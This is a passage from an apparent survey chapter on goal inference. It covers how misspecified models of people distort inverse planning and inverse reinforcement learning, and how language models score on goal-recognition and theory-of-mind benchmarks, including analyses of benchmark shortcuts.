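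The simulated agents also fit the design of both systems unusually well. They have one destination per trip, their beliefs do not change on the way, and they nearly always take a short route. The networks had to learn how the agents move, but all the agents they learned from followed the same rule. No observer in this study was designed for or trained on people who wander, run two errands on one trip, or turn back when they see a closed door. A later section covers what happens when a planner's movement rule is wrong.

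The list of 24 places is also fixed. The bottleneck network's reports have one output for each place, so handling an open-ended set of destinations would require redesigning them.

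## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's assumed model of an agent and how the agent actually behaves. Leaving a goal off the observer's list causes similar errors. The corridor from the explanation of inverse planning is the simplest example.

### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the agent starts halfway between A and B and wants to reach C, the door beyond A, but the observer considers only A and B. With β = 1 and equal priors as before, the observer assigns A a probability of 0.9975 when the agent reaches it after three steps, but the agent then walks on toward C.

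If an agent wants A and is standing on it, a step in either direction adds the same distance, because the agent will have to come back. The first step past A therefore has a likelihood of 0.5 under A. Its likelihood under B is only 0.119, since it leads away from B, so the step raises the observer's confidence in A to 99.94%. Every later step leads away from both goals and has a likelihood of 0.119 under each, so the observer's confidence in A stays at 99.94% however far the agent walks.

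A stricter rule, that agents stop for good when they reach their goal, would do no better. The agent's first step past A would rule out A, and the observer would become certain that the goal is B, which is behind the agent.

Three steps in a row that each have a likelihood of 0.119 should make an observer suspicious, because together they have a probability of only 0.0017. But Bayes' rule compares the goals with one another, and a number that is equally bad for both cancels out. One remedy is to add a hypothesis called "some other goal". Suppose it has a prior of 0.1, which leaves 0.45 each for A and B. The observer can't plan for a goal it can't name, so it gives every step a likelihood of 0.5 under this hypothesis. Four steps past A, the products of prior and likelihood are:

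A: 0.45 × 0.881³ × 0.5 × 0.119³ = 0.00026

Some other goal: 0.1 × 0.5⁷ = 0.00078

The figure for B is negligible, so the probability of "some other goal" is 0.00078 / (0.00078 + 0.00026), or 75%.

| Position of the agent | A, if the list is A and B | A, with the extra hypothesis | Some other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 99.75% | 95.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 step past | 99.94% | 96.0% | 3.9% |
| 2 steps past | 99.94% | 85.4% | 14.6% |
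| 3 steps past | 99.94% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 steps past | 99.94% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

An observer with C on its list and equal priors would be 93% sure of C just two steps past A. The extra hypothesis is slower, and the observer learns from it only that the list is inadequate.

It also raises false alarms. Suppose an agent that does want A hesitates on the way, taking one step back and one forward. The two steps have a joint likelihood of 0.105 under A and 0.25 under "some other goal", so each hesitation makes "some other goal" 2.4 times as likely relative to A. The observer can't tell from such steps alone whether the agent has another goal or is pursuing A unreliably. But an assistant that is 99.94% sure has little reason to ask, and a later section covers how this affects its willingness to defer.

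### How much harm does a small error do?

Nobody has a perfect model of how people act, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. Researchers have studied this mostly for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that assigns a number to how good each outcome is to the agent. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

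The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the assumed behaviour only in tiny regions around the observed actions. Real people are unlikely to depart from the model in exactly those places.

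The encouraging result sets a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average covers only the situations the person encounters, so a mistake about situations that never arise does no harm.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails in a grid of nine squares, where moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, and a poor one in between.

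Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. One of their formulas limits the divergence when a person is more short-sighted than the observer assumes. Short-sightedness enters through the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. In one of their test grids, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, a person whose real factor is 0.9 has a limit of

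2 × 5 × 3 × (0.98 − 0.9) / ((1 − 0.98) × (1 − 0.9)) = 1,200

This is larger than the divergence could ever be in that grid, so here the formula guarantees nothing.

The experiments give more reason for optimism. In the grids, the observer had to infer how much a distant goal was worth to an agent that could also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. There was lava on the way, and 30% of moves slipped in the wrong direction. Short-sighted agents preferred the waypoint, and agents that underestimated how often they would slip preferred the goal. Under both biases, small errors in the model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

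Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had the observer infer the pad's position. They recorded 10 people and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed they were flying skilfully would infer the wrong position. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation of the players, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sudden failures.

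This was an easy kind of improvement, because every change moved the model straight towards the right answer and each test had only one unknown number. Psychologists who correct one bias in a model of real people don't know the right answer, and may make another part of the model worse.

### Which errors are harmless?

The effect of an error in the assumed model depends on its kind as well as its size. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which kinds of error still leave the inferred reward accurate enough, assuming unlimited data. One of their criteria is that the inferred reward must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. A weaker criterion requires only that the same behaviour is best under both rewards.

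They proved that an error in the model is harmless exactly when the real person acts as the model would predict for someone whose reward had been altered in a harmless way. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it doesn't change how the options rank.

This condition separates two errors that look alike. Suppose an observer assumes β = 1 but the person's real β is 2. The person acts exactly like someone with β = 1 and doubled rewards, so the observer infers doubled rewards but still gets the ranking right. But if the person is short-sighted and stops at the waypoint, an observer that assumes foresight can explain this only with a reward that makes the waypoint the best place to stop. This reverses the person's real ranking, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

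A bias can even help an observer infer a person's goals, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer that knows the person is an optimist learns which reward is larger.

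### A network in place of the model

Another response to misspecification is to stop assuming a model and train a network to predict what people do. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by merging into the left lane ahead of the driver, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect the driver to react waits for the driver to pass.

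The explicit model assumed that the driver cares about five things, including making progress and keeping away from other cars, and learned from data how much each one matters. It also assumed, unrealistically, that the driver knows the robot's plan. The network made no such assumptions and predicted the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models had already learned from data on a driver alone on the road.

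The first simulated driver fitted the explicit model exactly. With this model, the robot merged ahead of the driver before it had any data on how drivers react to other cars, because the model assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions. When the network was trained on recordings of a robot driving steadily near the driver, the robot using it never began to merge in front. Letting the robot gather its own data didn't help, because it never tried to merge and so never saw a driver make room. The network caught up only after the researchers gave it recordings of a robot that already merged well, and it needed about ten times as much data.

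Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in eight ways that broke the model's assumptions. One driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot with the explicit model did better at first with every altered driver. Given enough data, the network matched it with most of these drivers but never surpassed it.

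Part of this success was accidental, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a wrong model is good enough. The explicit model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The robot planned only a short way ahead, and over that distance the merge was not worthwhile against the real driver. The false prediction made it merge anyway, and because the merge helped later in the drive, the robot scored higher than it would have with a better prediction.

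The explicit model also tended to do better when the researchers trained both predictors on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. Again, this was partly luck, since several of the altered drivers were slower and easier to merge in front of. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network will generally do better if it has enough data of the right kind. In an earlier version of their task, the robot came up behind a driver who had to move over, and almost any wrong prediction still produced the right plan, so a robot's score is a poor measure of how well it predicts a person's behavior.

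Errors in the model of the person may matter more in other tasks. *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that a planner that accounted for its human partner benefited from doing so only when it had the exact model of the simulated partner it was playing with.

### Learning the biases from data

A compromise is to keep what a person wants separate from how the person plans, but to learn the planning part. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with 12 kinds of simulated agent in 14-by-14 grids. Six chose the action they calculated to be best. One of these was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inconsistent over time in one of two ways. The remaining six were noisy versions of these.

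The learned planner was a network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. In one version, it trained on 7,000 examples that included the agent's rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a noisily rational one, and inferred rewards by assuming the agent planned that way. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that made no allowance for noise. Each score is the reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

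| Agent | Network, optimal agent assumed | Network, noisy agent assumed | Network, planning learned | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Short-sighted, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
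| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning how the agents plan gave the best average score. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the exact planner scored 98.1% on the optimal agent and the learned planner only 86.9%. They concluded that the imprecision of a network planner hurts performance more than learning the biases helps.

The full results support this only for agents without noise. The exact planner scored higher than the learned one on all six of those agents, including the biased ones, but scored very badly on some of the noisy agents. Its scores therefore suffered mainly from its assumption about noise, and little from ignoring the biases. An exact planner with a suitable β might have beaten every other method, but the comparison doesn't include one. The test also put little weight on biases because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an observer can score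 well just by finding where the agent ends up.

A second version of the learned planner was given no rewards. It first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted its model of planning and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. Its average was 86.4%. Without the first stage, the average fell to 2.6%, and the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet this network predicted the agents without noise better than any other method did. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, while no other method exceeded 63.6%.

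### One behaviour, two opposite goals

This failure is an example of a general problem with identifiability, which is that the available behaviour may not single out the true goal even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't single out the goal if the observer knows nothing about how the agent plans.

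In one model, a person has a reward R, which covers what they want, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

Take the agent that walks to A. Perhaps it wants A and picks good steps. Or perhaps it hates A and is perfectly perverse, always picking the worst step for someone who wants to stay away. Write −R for the reward with every value reversed, and −p for the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its reverse. Then

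(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two explanations predict the same steps in every possible corridor, so no further observation can show which is correct. But a helper should clear the way to A if the first is correct, and keep the agent as far from A as possible if the second is.

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The perverse explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't rule it out.

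Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the truth. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that at every moment it wants to do exactly what it is doing. Both are short once the behaviour has been described. A sensible explanation has to include many details about people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the sensible explanation longer, but they present this as a conjecture, and the result about the perverse agent doesn't depend on it.

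In practice, the perverse agent is easy to exclude. An inverse planner excludes it by requiring β to be positive, and Shah and colleagues did something similar by starting from optimal agents. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions. They are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it, and they can't come from observation alone.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, but she could also have wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. The second explanation is implausible, but a positive β doesn't rule it out. To do that, the observer also needs to know that people tend to underestimate how long things take. SIPS builds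 in similar knowledge by assuming that people plan only part of the way.

Hong and colleagues avoided the problem of partial identifiability by assuming that the behaviour identifies the true reward. They suggested that future work should consider this problem together with misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses both.

### What labels and language can add

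The theorem still applies when a network is trained on more behaviour, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. A network that predicted people perfectly would only meet that assumption. It could still be very useful, since many tasks need only predictions, but any goals it inferred would also depend on its design, its starting point or its other training data.

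Labels can supply the missing information. Shah and colleagues gave their network the true rewards in 7,000 cases, from which it could learn how the agents' behaviour differed from what would have served them best. This assumes that the agents plan the same way in the unlabelled cases, and Shah and colleagues admit that people may well have different biases in different tasks.

With real people, someone has to label behaviour by judging what the person wanted, and these judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's answers about their own values depended on question order. A network trained on such labels will learn the labellers' assumptions, including any that are wrong.

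Language helps in a similar way. Under the theorem, saying "I want to go to A" is just another action, and an agent might always say the opposite of what it wants. The statement becomes evidence once the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. This assumes far less than a full theory of human planning, and it would settle the student's case if she said she had hoped to finish on time. The assumption is less reliable when people don't know their own reasons or have a motive to hide them.

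Text also contains many judgments about other people's mistakes, such as that somebody missed a train because she misread the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A network trained on text could plausibly pick up many of these assumptions without anyone having to specify them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such text contains people's interpretations of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

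The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. Her call is the same either way, but a program that produced it for the first reason would contain a calculation about the cards, while one that produced it for the second would contain a judgment of Bob's manner. Reading the program would therefore show which goal she had, provided its variables mean what their names suggest.

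## Language models asked to name an agent's goal

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Nobody writes an agent model into it, but the next word often depends on what somebody in the text wants. If a woman in a story carries four plates to the table and calls the children, the next few words will probably mention dinner, whereas if she wraps the plates in newspaper, they will probably mention a box. Training adjusts the network to correct bad predictions, so it tends to strengthen any part of the network that tracks what characters are trying to do.

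Text contains descriptions of behaviour and explanations of it, such as "she went back to the cupboard because she had forgotten the forks". These explanations are close to goal labels. Text also covers much of the everyday knowledge that Botvinick and colleagues doubted anyone could write down by hand.

But a network could take a shortcut and predict "dinner" because the word often appears near "plates" and "forks". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate over whether language models have theory of mind to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests although nobody had trained them to. He considered the ability a by-product of learning language. Other researchers soon disputed this, and GPT-4o scored slightly above chance on one later test.

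### Planning problems with a list of goals

Most of those tests concern beliefs. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, asked models to name goals. Each prompt described a small world in PDDL, a formal planning language, and gave the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The models received no worked examples or extra training. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether language models can determine a user's true goals, also using PDDL problems.

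The agent acts in one of four worlds. In Blocks World it stacks blocks, and the observer chooses among about 20 goals. Campus has only two goals and very short plans. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and has about seven goals. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven goals, but its plans run to about 52 actions.

The observer saw between 10% and 100% of the actions. The benchmark removes actions at random, so the remaining actions can come from anywhere in the plan, including the end. An assistant in a kitchen would see the first actions instead, which usually reveal less.

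For comparison, the researchers used a symbolic method based on landmarks. A landmark is an action that every possible plan for a goal must include. The program works out the landmarks for each goal in advance, then computes

score(goal) = landmarks observed so far / all landmarks for that goal

and names the goal with the highest score, or several if they tie. Suppose tea has four landmarks: filling the kettle, boiling it, putting a tea bag in a cup and pouring the water. Instant coffee has five, because someone also has to open the jar. After the kettle boils, tea scores 2/4 and coffee 2/5, so the program names tea, although the evidence fits both equally well. The method isn't Bayesian. It has no priors, and it doesn't ask how likely an agent with each goal would be to act as this one did.

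An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the observer named. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all problems, more than half of which come from Blocks World.

| Observer | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals named at 10% | Goals named at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
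| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B is a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, often returned nothing, so its scores are weak evidence of whether it could infer goals.

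### Naming five goals instead of one

When given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS scored more than 20 points higher than landmark counting. However, it returned nearly five goals per problem, while landmark counting returned little more than one. Returning more goals makes it more likely that one of them is correct, and an observer that returned every goal on the list would always be correct.

Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision. An answer scores zero if it leaves out the true goal, and otherwise scores 1 divided by the number of goals it names. Precision is the chance that an assistant would be right if it picked one of the named goals at random. With 10% of the actions, precision was 39.4% for landmark counting and 27.6% for GPT-OSS. With all the actions, GPT-OSS was slightly ahead, at 94.2% to landmark counting's 89.1%.

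A list of five goals can still help an assistant that can ask a question. The fair comparison would be with the five highest-scoring goals from landmark counting, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

Measuring precision also changes the assessment of GPT-4o. Its accuracy was about 44% with both the least and the most evidence, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it failed to integrate evidence. But it named 4.1 goals with the least evidence and only 1.8 with the most, so its precision rose. Random guessing gives a precision of about 1 divided by the number of candidates, however many goals are named. This is about 5% in Blocks World, where GPT-4o's precision rose from 14% to 26%, and 14% in Driverlog, where it rose from 17% to 36%. Dock-Worker Robots, which has the longest plans, was the only world where GPT-4o did no better than guessing after seeing every action, with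 a precision of 13%. GPT-4o therefore used some of the evidence in two of the three harder worlds, though far less than it could have.

GPT-5.4 became less accurate between seeing 10% and 30% of the actions, as its lists of possible goals shrank from 4.6 to 2.0. It ruled out goals faster than the evidence justified, which would be a problem in an assistant that acts once it has only one or two possibilities left.

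The last column of accuracy figures measures a simpler task than goal inference, because an observer that sees the whole plan only has to work out where everything ends up and check which goal the agent has reached. GPT-5.4 sometimes failed even at this, and in one problem it derived an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks. GPT-OSS usually used the same procedure on partial evidence, working out what the visible actions had achieved and looking for the goal that matched best. This is closer to comparing arrangements of blocks than to inverse planning, and it misled GPT-OSS when the agent was only partway through its plan.

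The prompt didn't mention that actions might be missing, so some sequences looked impossible, such as an agent putting down a block it had never picked up. GPT-OSS ignored such a gap in one problem, and in another it gave every goal the same score because of a gap. Landmark counting only checks for certain actions, so it can still score a sequence that looks impossible. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from the prompt.

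### Scores before reasoning

Gusmão and colleagues prompted each model to give every goal a probability first and then explain its reasoning. They chose this order to keep the explanation from swaying the probabilities. But a language model generates its output one piece at a time, so an explanation that comes after the probabilities can't improve them either.

The order probably didn't affect all the models equally. GPT-4o produced about 900 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, roughly what the scores and a short explanation require. GPT-OSS produced about 6,800 to 11,200. Most of that was presumably reasoning before its answer, so it could compare the goals before giving any scores. GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens, which suggests that it reasoned little before answering. The difference between GPT-OSS and the other two OpenAI models may therefore mostly reflect how much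 each model reasoned first.

Results on a related task support this explanation. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests planning under constraints, with problems written in Bangla. Models that reasoned before answering solved between 80.3% and 98.7% of the problems, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring highest, while models that answered directly solved at most 30.9%. Letting Qwen3.5-27B reason first raised its score by 49.4 points. Making plans differs from recognizing them, but both require keeping track of a long series of actions. Gusmão and colleagues list putting the reasoning before the answer as a next step.

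The models' explanations are poor evidence of how they reached their scores. In one problem, GPT-4o said that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, and all the models attended less to goals in the middle.

It is also unclear how much the models relied on familiar names. Earlier studies found that language models' success at planning collapses when the names of objects and actions are replaced with meaningless ones. Gusmão and colleagues haven't yet tried this with goal recognition. Landmark counting would give the same answers whatever the names were. It was also faster than any of the language models, averaging between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds per problem.

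### Does one model of people produce the answers?

An inverse planner uses the same agent model to predict what someone will do and to work out why they did it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's predictions and explanations are likewise consistent with a single model of people, even one that differs from ours, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

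In their main scenario, Jason is in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. The researchers described all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes to GPT-4o and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as his choice.

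GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules covering beliefs, desires and effort than with versions that left one of these out. The test was easy because Jason should open the box in 85% of cases. He has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. Still, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with the full set of rules than with a rule that always predicted he would open the box.

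The researchers then rewrote every case as a choice between two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. If GPT-4o applied the same general account of people to both versions, its answers to matching cases should nearly agree. The correlation between its answers was 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.78 when it inferred what the person believed from what he did, and only 0.18 when it inferred what he liked.

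The last test came closest to inverse planning. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions of what people would do, which gave the beliefs and desires it should infer from each action. These did not match well with the ones it inferred when asked directly, in either scenario. In a more lenient check, the researchers asked GPT-4o what a person with the beliefs and desires it had inferred would do. It failed this check because it too often did not predict the action it had just explained.

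Some of the disagreement between the fruit and film scenarios may be reasonable. A consistent observer could predict different choices in the two because they think people mind waiting 90 minutes more than walking 50 steps. But this can't explain the mismatches within a single scenario. Muchovej and colleagues didn't use human performance as their standard, so it is unclear how consistent people's answers would be.

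Doering and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 on one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and took the probabilities of its immediate answers. They expected other language models to perform similarly but had no evidence from models that reason before answering. They also pointed out that even a language model with consistent answers would lack the editable beliefs and desires of their bottleneck network.

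### Asking what someone wants

People often find out what others want by asking. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a persuasion game. A player tries to get another party to choose one of three proposals by revealing facts about them. The other party is a simple program that picks the best proposal according to its preferences and the facts it has. It lacks some of the facts, and revealing all of them would make it choose a different proposal from the one the player wants. The player therefore needs to know the program's preferences and which facts it already has. The program answers questions about both honestly.

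In the hidden version, the player had to find out the program's preferences and knowledge. People succeeded in 29% of games, 11% higher than o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024 whose score was not reliably above chance. In the other version, the screen showed the program's preferences and knowledge from the start, and o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%.

o1-preview could plan well once it had the other party's preferences, but it seldom obtained them. People asked about all of the program's information and preferences in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%. Moore and colleagues suggest that people ask because they have a causal model of others in which preferences matter. That may be right, but some of the asking could be habit, because people asked just as often when the answers were already in front of them. The game also provides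 little evidence of how well o1-preview infers goals from behaviour, because a player who asks gets a direct answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar gap between knowing a strategy and using it. In a game where two players prefer different concerts but want to go together, GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but did not do so when it played.

### Producing beliefs on purpose

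In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar active role in a world of rooms, people and objects. A typical task is to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends her to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve what one person believes about another's beliefs, or several goals at once.

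The August 2025 version of GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform people. On the 440 tasks that included a false belief, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%.

The 40 people came from a recruitment website and had passed two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues note that people with more expertise or motivation might do better. GPT-5's success varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, although the tasks were otherwise the same. The researchers think models may rely more on associations between words than people do.

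Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about what the characters believed. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 got at least one question wrong in 102 cases. It completed the task when it could act in 74 of these, and failed both versions in the other 28. If the two kinds of failure were independent, we would expect it to fail both in about 21 cases. An observer that used the same account of the characters' beliefs to answer questions and to act should show more overlap than this, unless most of its errors were random slips. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 behaved this way.

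The result is good evidence that GPT-5 could manage what others see, and therefore believe, in a world with clear rules. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell what others want, and Slater and colleagues say their results don't extend to desires or intentions.

### Scores of newer models

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested language models in September on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind, such as what one person thinks another believes. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. With a method called HOPTRACE, all four scored between 70.4% and 72.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost 27 points without any change to the model, so the way of questioning a model can matter more than the choice of model. The main runs did not request the models' extended thinking, which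 might have raised the scores.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) includes 1,309 questions about goals, desires and intentions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76.2% of them correctly, DeepSeek V4-Flash 69.0% and GPT-4o mini 68.8%. But GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored 74.4%. Either language models have hardly improved at inferring these since GPT-3.5, or the questions measure improvement poorly. The second seems more likely, since some questions may have disputed answers and others may need little inference.

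### Tests that a simple rule can pass

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hi-ToM test needs no inference. Its stories describe people entering and leaving a room while someone moves an object. A question might be where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A model that the researchers trained on Hi-ToM did better on questions with longer chains of people, which should be harder. It did better because the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left. This rule ignores everyone else in the question, yet it is right 95% of the time overall and 99% of the time on the longest chains.

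The researchers then checked eight tests for such shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample from each test and asked it to suggest simple rules. They turned each rule into a program, ran it on other questions, and counted it as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured whether surface features, such as an answer's length, were related to correctness. Four tests failed: Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. The shortcuts scored over 10% higher on these tests than GPT-4o did when it answered normally.

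Four tests passed, but this means only that the search found no shortcut in them. The search could miss a rule that the language model didn't generate, or one too complicated to state briefly.

Shortcuts were more common in questions about beliefs than in questions about intentions, which is mildly encouraging for tests of goal inference. Beliefs in these stories usually depend on who was in the room when something moved, and a program can track that without considering what anyone wants. This is a reason for caution about Slater and colleagues' result, since they adapted their tasks from ExploreToM. A shortcut for answering questions wouldn't necessarily help a model that has to act, but they too list shortcuts among the possible explanations for their results.

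### Training without the known shortcuts

Shortcuts do more damage when a test also supplies the training data. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on ExploreToM, its score on that test rose from 49.5% to over 93%, but its score on another test, Hi-ToM, fell from 38.5% to about 32%.

They then used the four tests that had passed their check to compare two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning and an answer several times for each question, without being told how to reason about people, and training makes responses like those that reached the right answer more likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.

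| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM stories | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Questions about beliefs about beliefs, after training only on simpler ones | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO conversations, after training on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM stories with a detail changed to reverse the answer | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| MMToM questions about video and text | 45.0 | 74.3 | 83.3 |

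The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because their questions differ from those in training. Supervised training made the model worse at understanding conversations, while reinforcement learning made it slightly better. When the researchers changed a story so that, for example, a character disliked something instead of liking it, both models lost accuracy, but the one trained by reinforcement learning lost less than half as much.

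On OpenToM, reinforcement learning beat supervised training only when the model wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it reached 78.7%. Zhong and colleagues don't report supervised training on written reasoning, so some of the advantage may come from the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning. On ToMATO, the advantage over supervised training was 3.6 points for questions about intentions, 3.3 for desires and 1.3 for beliefs. These gains are modest, and the method still needs a correct answer for every training question.

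In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) replaced a language model's free reasoning with a single if-then rule. Earlier work had found that language models often infer correctly what a person believes but then fail to predict what the person will do. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. Before answering, the model might write that if the barista believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. This rule is a very small model of an agent, and the network writes a new one for each story.

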